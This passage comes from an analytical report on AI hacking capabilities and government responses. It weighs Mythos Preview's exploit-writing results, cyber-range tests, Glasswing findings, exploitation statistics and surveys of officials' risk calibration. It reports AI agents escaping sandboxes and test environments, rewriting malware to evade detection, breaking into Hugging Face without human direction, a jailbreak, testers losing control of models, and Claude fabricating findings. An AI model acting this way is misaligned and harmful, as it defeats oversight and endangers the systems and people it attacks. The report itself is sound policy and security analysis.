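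On 26 November Republicans on the House Homeland Security Committee asked Anthropic to testify. Their letter (House Committee on Homeland Security, 2025) repeated the claim that this was the first attack of its kind, but also included Anthropic's admission that Claude had fabricated findings. The committee's press release, *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025), called the operation "AI-Assisted, Partially Autonomous", a more restrained description than Anthropic's own headline. These non-expert officials had read the finding carefully but had no independent evidence about it. The other companies they invited were Google, which sells AI and security services, and Quantum Xchange, which sells encryption. This is one of the best examples for the third view, because more technical knowledge would not have given the committee the missing data.

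Later evidence makes Anthropic's account more believable. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), the company wrote that the methods it had described in November had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, from state spies to lone individuals. In one case, a group that Anthropic linked to Russian espionage used AI agents to rewrite its malware whenever a security product detected it. This time Anthropic included indicators. It also noted that Microsoft had reported in July on the group's method of attacking people through hotel Wi-Fi. Microsoft's report supports the account of the break-ins but not of AI's part in them. The break-in at Hugging Face in July showed more directly that models could carry out an attack with little human help.

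Nobody outside Anthropic has published a check of the 2025 campaign itself, so the 80 to 90% figure is still the company's own estimate. Researchers were right to ask for more detail, but treating the whole danger as marketing now looks wrong.

### The swings in US policy

Before April 2026 the Trump administration resisted most AI regulation. After companies with early access to Mythos warned that it could threaten critical infrastructure, some officials favoured strict controls. Kevin Hassett, the White House economic adviser, suggested that developers should have to prove a model safe before release, as drug companies do. Figures allied with Silicon Valley pushed back, according to Leicht and Phillips-Robins, and the executive order that Trump signed on 2 June made early testing voluntary. The administration imposed the export ban ten days later and withdrew it 18 days after that.

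The administration's position continued to swing in the autumn. On 14 September Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", as the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). By the end of the month the administration had a voluntary safety pact with the large AI companies. On 4 October Trump announced an AI task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026).

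Some of these changes were reasonable responses to news, since officials learned about Mythos in the spring and about the jailbreak in June. The "hoax" remark is harder to defend this way. It came after the Hugging Face break-in and UK AISI's account of losing control of the models it was testing, and only days after Anthropic's September report. The president's language had become more dismissive since June even though the evidence of danger had grown. But Trump was talking about human extinction, and someone can reject that fear and still worry about hacking.

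Leicht and Phillips-Robins predicted in July that intelligence agencies or the military would become the easy fallback if civilian agencies lacked the capacity to respond. Putting Clayton, an intelligence chief, in charge of a task force is a step in that direction, though it doesn't mean that intelligence agencies have taken over the regulation of AI.

### How well this explains the Fable case

Weak procedure explains the speed and secrecy of the June order better than ignorance does. The government had plenty of expertise available at the NSA and CAISI, but no rule required Lutnick to wait for a proper test or give his reasons.

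This view also helps to explain why officials acted against Fable 5. By one account Jassy raised the jailbreak only in passing, which is close to what Leicht and Phillips-Robins mean by a streetlight. Meanwhile, hackers were using Anthropic's older Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and Anthropic said in its September report that it had found no malicious hacking with Fable or Mythos. That comparison comes from Anthropic, far fewer people had access to Mythos, and officials considered Mythos a far more serious threat. Even so, officials acted on a report of a possible danger, and their order left on sale the models that hackers were already using.

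The dispute with Anthropic also explains part of the response. If officials had cared only about the jailbreak, they would have had less reason to complain about the company's attitude or to want promises of future cooperation before lifting the order.

But hostility to Anthropic cannot fully explain the response. Leicht and Phillips-Robins write that in June the administration also barred the public release of OpenAI's latest model over similar cyber risks, and lifted both restrictions at the end of the month. OpenAI had no comparable feud with the Pentagon. British ministers and the Five Eyes cyber agencies, who had no known quarrel with Anthropic, were also alarmed. Their concern suggests that much of the American alarm was sincere, even if the Pentagon's feud with Anthropic made the response harsher.

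Ignorance still seems to explain part of the response. On 15 June, officials reportedly demanded guardrails that nobody could bypass. Neither a commercial interest nor a missing procedure explains that demand, and the simplest explanation is that the officials did not know such guardrails were impossible.

Explanations based on incentives can also be made to fit opposite outcomes, so either outcome gives them little support. A critic can say that Amazon spoke up about the jailbreak to hurt a competitor, but could have said that it was protecting its investment if it had kept quiet. The claim about procedure is easier to test because it predicts that the same officials would make more consistent decisions if they had to consult particular experts and publish their reasons.

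Better-informed officials would probably have helped in June even without a new procedure. On the first call, an official who understood uplift could have asked for the comparison with weaker models that Anthropic later ran. A procedure that required the comparison would still need capable people to run it, and Ball puts CAISI's budget at less than $10 million.

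## Whether Mythos marked a new level of danger

Practitioners and officials disagree partly about whether Mythos Preview could do dangerous things that earlier models could not. The public evidence suggests it was far better at turning flaws into working exploits, and probably somewhat better at finding them. Newer models have overtaken it. Counts of real attacks rose only modestly in the first half of 2026, but Anthropic announced Mythos Preview only in April, and only selected organisations could use a model like it until June.

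### Anthropic's own tests

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which Anthropic had Mythos Preview and its previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, write exploits for flaws in the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 had found the flaws in the part of Firefox that runs websites' code, and Firefox's maker, Mozilla, had since fixed them. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times.

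In the made-up odds for the clinic's booking program, this is the step from a confirmed flaw to an exploit. If a better model raised the chance of success at that step from 30% to 60%, the chance that a newly reported flaw leads to serious damage would rise from 2.4% to 4.8%. The clinic's defences would still stop most attacks.

Anthropic also ran its models once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points in about 1,000 open-source projects. It graded the crashes they caused on five levels, from a simple crash to complete control of the program. Opus 4.6 caused about 250 to 275 crashes on the lowest two levels and one on the third. Mythos Preview caused 595 on the lowest two and a handful on the next two, and it took complete control of ten programs, which Opus 4.6 never did. Ten successes in 7,000 runs is a low rate, but an attacker can afford many runs. Anthropic's search of OpenBSD took a thousand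 runs, cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings besides the flaw that Anthropic publicised.

Anthropic designed and graded these tests, and it had reason to want impressive results for its announcement. But it also reported failures. For example, Mythos Preview found a flaw in software that keeps cloud customers' programs apart on shared machines, but could not write a working exploit for it.

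Some Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to work on an exploit overnight and had a complete, working one the next morning. This is some evidence that non-experts can also gain a lot from the model. However, employees of an AI company are probably better at using models than ordinary criminals are, and a few successes do not show how often such requests fail.

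### UK AISI's results from April to December

UK AISI, which does not sell models, also found a large improvement. It reported in April that Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The model completed The Last Ones, the undefended 32-step range, in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It did not complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system. It got stuck in the ordinary IT part of that network, so the failure is little evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

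For about three weeks, Mythos Preview was the only model to have finished The Last Ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then finished it in 2 of 10 attempts and beat Mythos Preview on a range of capture-the-flag tasks, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). With so few attempts, 2 in 10 is practically the same result as Mythos Preview's 3 in 10, which could plausibly reflect a true success rate from about 7% to 65%.

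In May, UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. The testers noted that a developer can improve a model substantially without announcing a new one.

The April results are now well out of date. On 1 December, UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described a harder range, which the institute had built in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre. Zero Energy has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and its builders did not plant a way in. OpenAI's two newest Astra models solved it in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released by July, never solved it.

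| Results published | Model | Range | Attempts completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| April | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 2 of 10 |
| May | Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
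| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). But the model's safeguards were off, and a setup error gave it a head start. Zero Energy resembles a real company more closely than The Last Ones does, but it had no security team watching the network who could have noticed the intruder and cut the connection. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the National Cyber Security Centre still urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

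In November, Anthropic released Mythos 5.2, which it said was better at finding flaws and less prone to escape from test environments, according to *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026).

Anyone can now download a model with similar skills. On 8 December, UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the model, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had matched Mythos 5 on three new ranges. Moonshot AI published the model's weights in November, five months after Anthropic released Mythos 5, which is within the four-to-seven-month lag UK AISI had estimated in July. Whether Mythos was uniquely dangerous in the spring now matters mainly for judging what governments did then.

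### What the sceptics tested

Newport cites Philo Groves, who pointed out that Mythos's attack on Firefox worked only with common protections turned off. This is probably true of the 181 exploits. Anthropic said that the earlier Opus 4.6 exploits worked only in a test environment without the browser's sandbox, a barrier that limits the damage from such flaws. It then repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview. The 181 exploits would therefore probably not be enough to break into a computer with the sandbox on. The comparison between the two models still holds if both faced the same weakened browser. Carlini and colleagues also report that in another case Mythos Preview combined four flaws to escape a browser's sandbox.

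The sceptics' best-known experiment comes from Anthropic's competitor Aisle. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort took flaws that Anthropic had showcased, isolated the relevant code, and asked eight small, cheap models whether anything was wrong with it. All eight spotted a serious flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. Only one fully worked out a subtler flaw in OpenBSD, and another judged that code safe.

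This experiment was too easy a test because Fort had already done the searching. Suppose the booking program has 10,000 functions, or small units of code, and one of them has the long-name flaw. A model that is shown only that function and asked whether it is safe has a far easier task than a model given the whole program. The model searching the whole program also has to avoid flagging the other 9,999 functions. If it wrongly flags just 1% of them, the clinic's programmers get about 100 false alarms along with the one real flaw.

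Most of the small models could not reliably tell faulty code from repaired code. After a reader raised this problem, Fort tested six of them on the FreeBSD code before and after its repair, running each model three times on each version. They found the flaw in all 18 runs on the faulty version, but also reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired version. Their false-alarm rate on ordinary code would probably be lower, because the repaired function looks almost the same as the faulty one.

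Fort acknowledges that the experiment did not involve searching a whole codebase. He argues that a well-built system can narrow the search and filter out mistakes, so the model inside it matters less. Aisle's record partly supports this. The company says that outsiders have validated more than 180 flaws it found with a range of models, including 15 in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. So skilled defenders did not need Mythos to find serious flaws. But an unskilled attacker would not have Aisle's system, whereas Anthropic's instructions to Mythos Preview were little more than a request to find a vulnerability.

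The small models did much worse than Mythos at writing exploits. They could discuss how someone might attack the FreeBSD flaw, but none came up with the method Mythos used. Fort writes that this creative step is where Mythos-class capability "genuinely separates". He did not test whether the small models' own ideas worked.

The sceptics have better evidence about Mythos Preview's ability to find flaws. The makers of curl, a heavily audited tool for transferring data, had reportedly used several AI scanners before Mythos Preview examined their code. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview found a single low-severity flaw, and that curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it beat the earlier tools. Schneier's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* makes the broader claim that Mythos is no better than other models at finding vulnerabilities.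 Mozilla's results with Firefox seem to conflict with that claim. Recorded Future's *H1 2026 Malware and Vulnerability Trends* (2026) reports that Mozilla fixed 271 flaws found by Mythos Preview, compared with 22 after its earlier work with Opus 4.6. But Mozilla may have searched much harder with Mythos Preview, and nobody has published a comparison that gives each model the same budget.

### A jump or the next step in a trend

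Meserole told the House subcommittee that Mythos was not a sudden jump. Early in 2025, researchers had forecast that the best score on a well-known programming test would reach 87% a year later. Mythos scored 93%, and other leading models scored about 80%. But that test measures how well a model fixes ordinary software problems, while Mythos stood out most at writing exploits.

On hacking, Meserole pointed to how many previously unknown flaws AI systems had found. One system found a flaw in a popular database in 2024, researchers at Berkeley found 15 flaws in the spring of 2025, and Google had found about 20 by that August. Anthropic then reported more than 500 with Opus 4.6 and thousands with Mythos Preview. The earlier finds show that AI systems could find such flaws before Mythos. But the counts don't establish a trend to compare Mythos against, because each depends on how much somebody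 spent on searching. Meserole's message also suits the developers that fund his organisation, since a steady trend gives governments less reason for emergency rules.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Much of Mythos Preview's lead came from four sets of tests: UK AISI's cyber ranges, ExploitBench, ExploitGym, and one created by Anthropic. Anthropic also supported the development of ExploitBench and ExploitGym, so the independent evidence for a jump is weaker than an index of about fifteen benchmarks would suggest.

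UK AISI's measurements agree with Epoch AI's, though. The institute estimates the length of task that a model can complete with an 80% success rate, measured by the hours an expert would need. This is probably the figure behind the British ministers' claim about doubling. In November 2025 UK AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and by February it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months. Leaving out any one model kept the February estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were then well above even the faster trend. It is hard to say how far above, because the test suite had only six tasks of eight hours or more and Mythos Preview completed all of them every time. UK AISI could not tell whether the two models were an isolated break from the trend or the start of a faster one.

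Some people also saw no jump because the tests had become too easy. Newport describes the rise from Opus 4.6's 66.6% to Mythos's 83.1% on a cybersecurity benchmark as solid incremental progress, but the share of failed tasks fell by about half, from 33.4% to 16.9%. Epoch AI adds that some of the people who found Mythos no better than GPT-5.5 had used an early, weaker version of Mythos in their comparison.

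Mythos Preview was probably a jump in the ability to write exploits, equal to several months of normal progress. If Epoch AI's estimate is right, the earlier trend would have produced a similar model by about November 2026, so the jump left defenders with about seven months less to prepare.

A model can be on trend and still be the first to do something dangerous. An attack that needs 32 steps fails if any one of them fails. If a model succeeds at each step 90% of the time, and the steps are independent, it completes the whole attack about 3% of the time (0.9^32). At 95% per step, that rises to 19%, and at 98%, to 52%. Steady improvement at each step can therefore take a model from almost never finishing to usually finishing. UK AISI's April results looked a bit like this. The average number of steps completed rose by only about a third between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, but full completions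 went from none to 3 in 10.

Falling costs can have a similar effect. Suppose that breaking into a clinic takes $8,000 of an attacker's time and brings in a $3,000 ransom, so the attack isn't worthwhile. If the cost halves every six months, it will be $2,000 after a year. Even though the cost fell at a steady rate, clinics with similar defences all become worth attacking at about the same time. Meserole made much the same argument about small water companies and hospitals, so he considered the danger real even though he thought the models were on trend.

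### What Project Glasswing found and fixed

Anthropic reported that by 22 May, about 50 partners in Project Glasswing had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software. Outsiders cannot check most of these, but Epoch AI found that in May, 21 notable organisations publicly disclosed 262% more high- and critical-severity flaws than their 2025 baseline. Some of this increase probably came from spending, since Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use of its models.

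Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 possible flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202 and found that 90.6% were real and 62.4% deserved a high or critical rating. This is much better evidence than Anthropic offered in April, when it announced "thousands" of flaws but contractors had reviewed only 198 reports.

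The people who maintain the software rated the findings as less severe than Claude did. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Patrick Garrity (2026) of VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, compared the findings that both had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%. Maintainers often know whether an attacker could reach a flaw in practice, so their ratings are probably the better guide to danger.

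By any of Anthropic's counts, Claude is finding flaws far faster than maintainers are fixing them. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers by late May, and they had patched 75. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that by 9 November Anthropic counted 37,966 findings of every severity, but had made only 7,349 of them public and marked 217 as fixed. Later that month Anthropic reported 629 confirmed patches among 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 projects, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). Anthropic's figures had also conflicted in September, when its dashboard showed 421 patches and its public ledger of findings showed 202. Maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, so even the higher numbers may be too low.

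Companies do better with their own code. Mozilla fixed its 271 flaws in one release, and Anthropic says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Volunteers maintain much open-source software, and some of them asked Anthropic to slow down its reports. Starting in January 2027, Anthropic plans to disclose serious flaws after 30 days instead of the usual 90. Users would learn of these flaws sooner, but so would attackers, and many maintainers are already behind.

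### Attacks outside the laboratory

If Mythos had quickly made the world more dangerous, attackers should have used more flaws, or used them sooner. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) counted 495 flaws that attackers were first known to have used in the first half of 2026. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation* counted 432 for the same months of 2025. Recorded Future, another security company, found a steeper rise, from 161 to 215.

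| Measure | Before 2026 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Newly exploited flaws (Garrity, VulnCheck) | 432 in the first half of 2025 | 495 |
| Exploited flaws (Recorded Future) | 161 in the first half of 2025 | 215 |
| Flaws exploited within 31 days of publication (Garrity) | 194 in 2025's comparison period | About 200 |
| Share of exploited flaws that attackers used by the day of publication (Garrity) | 28.9% in 2025 | 23.4% |
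| Median time from publication to known exploitation (Garrity) | 120 days in 2025 | 80 days |

The totals vary widely between lists. For the same six months, Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* lists 239 exploited flaws and puts the US government's list at 82. A list should therefore be compared only with its own earlier totals, and even then a rise may mean that more people were looking. A third of the flaws on VulnCheck's list were in website-building software such as WordPress, where several companies have expanded their reporting since 2024.

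The share of exploited flaws that attackers used on or before the day of publication is a better test of whether they are finding unknown flaws first. That share fell back to about its 2024 level. The number of flaws exploited within a month of publication barely changed, although 45% more flaws were published than in the previous six months.

The drop in the median from 120 to 80 days is more worrying, but attackers were already getting faster before Mythos. Rapid7 (2026), another security company, found that the median time from a flaw's publication to its appearance on the US government's list fell from 8.5 days to 5.0 during 2025. Rapid7's *Nearly Two-Thirds of Vulnerabilities Exploited in Q2 2026 Required No User Interaction* (2026) gives a more alarming figure for the second quarter of 2026. Newly exploited vulnerabilities rose from 8% to 40%, apparently as a share of all the exploited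 flaws the company tracked. VulnCheck's half-year figures show no change that large, though they would obscure one that began in April.

Anthropic's tests suggest that attacks could get much faster still. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview turned recently published flaws in Firefox and Windows into exploits in hours instead of weeks. However, attackers usually take much longer than weeks, with a median of 80 days, so the time needed to write an exploit is probably not what delays them for most flaws. Saving a few weeks would matter most for the flaws that attackers already try to exploit quickly.

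Garrity also found that attackers had used 14 of 1,061 flaws attributed to AI-assisted discovery, or 1.3%, about the same share as for all flaws. By November, VulnCheck had traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had used two of them. These counts don't measure how much AI helps attackers, because they cover only flaws that researchers found with AI and reported. If a criminal uses AI to find a flaw, or to write an exploit for an old one, the flaw appears in the records like any other. The low numbers may also mean that defenders fixed the flaws in time.

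Garrity concludes that the available evidence does not support the hype about AI and vulnerabilities, and that the impact so far is "real but modest". That is a fair reading of data that end in June. But half of the period they cover came before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and evidence of an attack often surfaces months later. The counts also provide almost no evidence about the second half of the year, when Mythos-class skills became much more widely available.

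Investigators have also confirmed cases of attackers using AI, some of them well before April. Anthropic reported the Chinese espionage campaign in November 2025. Meserole describes malware from the same autumn that used AI models to write parts of its own code as it ran, and unskilled criminals who sold ransomware written by AI. In the first half of 2026, Recorded Future found that most attackers still used AI to speed up familiar methods. One example was Android malware that used Google's Gemini to help it stay on a phone. The criminal exploit that Google announced in May was more advanced. OpenAI's models went further still when they broke into Hugging Face in July, but no criminal was directing them.

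None of these is a confirmed case of criminals using a Mythos-class model, and such cases may become harder to confirm. Anthropic learned of the espionage campaign because the hackers were using its service. If attackers download Kimi K3.1 Pro and run it on their own machines, its developer will have no record of what they do, and investigators will have to infer the use of AI from the traces left by the attack.

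## Whether experts judge AI risk better than officials do

Technical knowledge helps people understand what a test found, but it is less clear that it helps them estimate the odds of what will happen next. Practitioners who blame the government's response on ignorance assume that people who know the technology judge its dangers more accurately, yet experts on AI and biology have recently made large forecasting errors in both directions. Officials have a poor record too, although the best study of their judgement was not about AI.

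### What officials believe

In *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed 111 American national security specialists for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. They invited 350 people through their professional networks, asked participants to suggest others, and offered $150 for a completed survey. The project had support from the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on developing superintelligent AI until scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

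Most respondents (87%) worked or had worked for the US government, with a median of ten years' service. Nearly all (93%) had dealt with AI policy, risk or strategy, but only 16% named cybersecurity as a main area of expertise. They probably know more about AI than most ministers or legislators do, though few probably test models for a living. The researchers warn that their method probably attracted people who already saw AI as an important issue.

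The median respondent expected AI to match human knowledge and intelligence in every field by 2032, and saw a 33% chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. The middle half of estimates for loss of control ranged from 15% to 75%. About a quarter of respondents saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050.

The researchers also asked how high a risk of catastrophe society should accept in exchange for the benefits of leading in AI. Only 56 people gave a concrete answer both to this question and to the one about the actual risk. They report that 61% of this group, about 34 people, put the actual risk at or above their own limit. Nine of those 34 chose the same range for both answers, such as "1% to under 5%", and may have thought the risk was slightly below their limit. The result also reflects low tolerance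 as much as high estimates. Someone who sees a 2% risk and would accept only 0.5% is counted the same way as someone who sees a 40% risk and would accept 10%.

Some of the people who presented the survey made the results sound firmer than they were, even though they knew the data well. In the foreword, a retired general and the chief executive of the Institute for Security and Technology wrote that a majority of respondents put the risk at or above their limit, but didn't mention that about half had not answered both questions. In a web summary with the same title, the institute wrote that 33% of respondents expected AI to escape human control within ten years, when 33% was the median probability respondents gave. At the launch event, Tkeshelashvili said respondents were "very confident" that this would happen, according to Mauro (2026), in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers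 Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, although someone who gives it a 33% chance thinks it probably won't. Careful test results lose their qualifications in much the same way before they reach officials.

Forty-two respondents, mostly cybersecurity experts, answered extra questions about hacking. Of these, 57% expected AI to help attackers more than defenders, and 92% thought AI agents could already find software vulnerabilities on their own. They were right about the agents, but this took no foresight, because Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview three weeks before the survey opened. None of them was highly confident that operators could regain control of an AI system that went beyond its task in cyberspace. This caution seems to show more foresight, because the survey closed on 15 July, the day before Hugging Face disclosed its break-in.

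*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed people who were much closer than these specialists to the typical non-expert official. It covered 524 elected county, city and township officials in spring 2022 and 504 a year later, after OpenAI had released ChatGPT. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74%, with the largest increase among Republicans (43% to 68%). The share who expected AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be negative rose from 35% to 55%. About half (52%) said they would not feel adequately informed if they had to make decisions about AI, while 30% said they would.

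Officials' opinions can change a great deal in a year. The change may have been a sensible reaction to an impressive new product or an overreaction to the news coverage, and there is no way to tell which from a forecast about 2100.

### Experts and the public

Several studies compare AI experts with the general public. The public is not a stand-in for officials, who get briefings, sometimes see classified evidence, and can lose their jobs over a bad decision. The comparisons still show how the opinions of people who work on AI differ from those of people who don't.

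On average, the experts are less worried than the public. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) asked 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts to rate possible developments, such as AI creating many jobs or coming to see humans as a threat. On a scale from −100 to +100, the experts' average scores were 19 for risk and 15 for usefulness, while the public's were 35 and −5. When the experts judged whether a development would be good overall, its benefits counted about three times as much as its risks, compared with about twice as much for the public. However, only 57 of the 119 described themselves as experts or recognised authorities, and the rest said they were well informed or had basic knowledge.

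Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024), in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, found a similar gap in the United States. They asked 120 AI researchers and 400 registered voters about 18 risks, from loss of privacy to the collapse of civilisation. Voters rated the risks as more likely and more damaging than the researchers did, and the gap was especially wide for deliberate misuse, such as terrorists using AI weapons. Voters were also more in favour of slowing AI development.

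The largest of these surveys, reported in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), covered 4,260 AI researchers around the world. Of these, 9% thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28% of the British public in an earlier official survey. The two groups agreed that the three most likely harms were disinformation, the use of people's data without consent, and cybercrime. O'Donovan and colleagues also describe a Pew Research Center survey of 1,013 AI experts, who were more optimistic than the public but, like the public, wanted more regulation.

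The experts may be less worried than voters because they understand AI better. But people who think AI is harmful are less likely to work in the field, and people who work in it gain when it grows. Any of these could explain the gap, and these surveys cannot show which does. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the experts are complacent or the voters alarmist.

Few of the experts contacted took part. O'Donovan and colleagues had a response rate of under 8%, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues emailed 8,000 researchers, of whom only 120 agreed to participate. If researchers with strong views were more likely to reply, the results could misrepresent the field in either direction.

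### Which experts

Experts' answers about AI risk also depend on the question asked. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers to name the one thing that most worried them about AI, only 3% named a threat to humanity's existence. The most common answer was malicious use (11%), followed by careless or inappropriate use (10%) and misinformation (9%). O'Donovan's team published the results in March 2026 but ran the survey in June and July 2024, nearly two years before Mythos Preview.

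Another survey seems to show the opposite. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports that roughly 40% of the conference authors surveyed by the research group AI Impacts saw more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes. The same researcher could give both answers, since they might see a 10% chance of catastrophe in the coming decades and still worry most about criminals, who are misusing AI already. An official could cite either survey, depending on whether they wanted to show that scientists were alarmed or calm.

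Field surveyed 111 AI experts, most of them academics, to find out why they disagree. 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% also thought people generally overstate those risks. The least concerned respondents were the least familiar with the ideas of AI safety research. Among all respondents, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. This is the idea that advanced AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival.

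People who are already worried about AI have more reason to read about AI safety, so their concern may have come before their knowledge, and not having read about it may not be why other experts are calm. Field recruited most of the safety researchers he surveyed through a fellowship he belonged to, and only 10% of the people he emailed replied. The most concerned respondents also knew slightly less about standard machine learning methods.

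None of these surveys measures the kind of expertise that mattered most in June. People who cite "the experts" in the dispute over Fable 5 often don't specify the experts' field. Someone can know a great deal about instrumental convergence without knowing how quickly hospitals install patches. Moussouris knows how companies handle software flaws, but that does not make her an authority on how fast models will improve.

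### How often confident officials are wrong

Opinion surveys cannot show who is right. To measure calibration, or how closely people's confidence matches how often they are right, researchers need many judgements they can check.

Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, collected 63,130 probability estimates from 1,894 national security officials from more than 40 NATO members and partner countries. The officials were studying at four military colleges and similar institutions. In most classes over 90% took part, so non-response is a much smaller problem than in the expert surveys. Each official estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements about military, economic and political affairs was true. One statement was that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined.

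The officials were far too confident. Statements they rated 90% likely to be true were true only 57% of the time, and those they rated 10% likely were true 32% of the time. Even when they claimed complete certainty, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. They did about as well as 775 members of the public who took one of the same surveys online.

Suppose an adviser this overconfident gives a minister 100 warnings, each putting the chance that a jailbreak exposes a dangerous skill at 90%. The minister expects 10 false alarms and gets 43. Suppose also that restricting a model costs $70 million each time and prevents $100 million of damage when the warning is right. If the 90% were accurate, each restriction would gain $20 million on average (0.9 × 100 − 70). Because only 57% of the warnings are right, each restriction loses $13 million on average (0.57 × 100 − 70). The minister makes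 the wrong choice despite weighing the costs and benefits correctly, because the adviser's estimate was too high.

The same adviser would also miss real dangers. If the adviser puts the chance of danger at 10% on another 100 occasions, and the minister ignores all of those reports, the danger will turn out to be real in about 32 cases instead of 10. Overconfidence therefore leads to underreaction as well as overreaction.

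Friedman scored each judgement by squaring the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for true, 0 for false), so a lower score is better. The adviser's 90% warnings would score 0.354 on average (0.57 × 0.1² + 0.43 × 0.9²). Someone who knew nothing and always answered 50% would score 0.25. Across the whole survey, 68% of the officials did worse than 0.25. They could usually tell likelier statements from less likely ones, but their overconfidence hurt their scores more than that knowledge helped.

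They also leaned towards believing whatever statement they were judging. In one experiment, half of the officials estimated the chance that the jihadist group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than Islamic State since 2010, and the other half estimated the chance of the reverse. The average answers to such a pair should add up to 100%, but across 280 pairs they added up to 110%. Friedman thinks this tendency may contribute to threat inflation.

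The wording of a question could affect how a government sees a finding. Officials asked how likely a jailbreak is to be dangerous might say 60%, while another group asked how likely it is to be harmless might say 50%, which implies only a 50% chance that it is dangerous. The bias could also favour a developer if officials start from the company's claim that its model is safe.

An important weakness of the study is that it measures officials' quick intuitions, because they put less effort into a survey than into a real decision. Friedman cites an earlier analysis of 1,514 forecasts that Canadian intelligence analysts made as part of their work, which found that they had been too cautious. Slower procedures may therefore reduce overconfidence or even reverse it. The June order came a day after Jassy raised the jailbreak with Bessent, which left little time for such procedures.

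#### Whether officials learn from evidence

Friedman also tested whether officials would adjust their estimates after being warned about overconfidence. Before the survey, he gave a random group a short text explaining that earlier participants had been overconfident and that almost all of them would have scored better if they had been less certain. Officials spent an average of two minutes on the text. Their average score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for officials who had not read it, almost entirely because they made more cautious estimates.

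This is encouraging for such brief training, but the trained officials still did worse on average than someone who always answered 50%. Each official took only one survey, so Friedman could not test whether the effect lasted. He cites a study by other researchers in which longer training, consisting of six instructional videos, made intelligence analysts' judgements more accurate.

But it is easier to learn that people in general are overconfident than to change one's mind about a particular danger. An official who has publicly called a model a cyberweapon has a reputation to protect, while Friedman's participants had nothing at stake.

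### How well experts forecast AI

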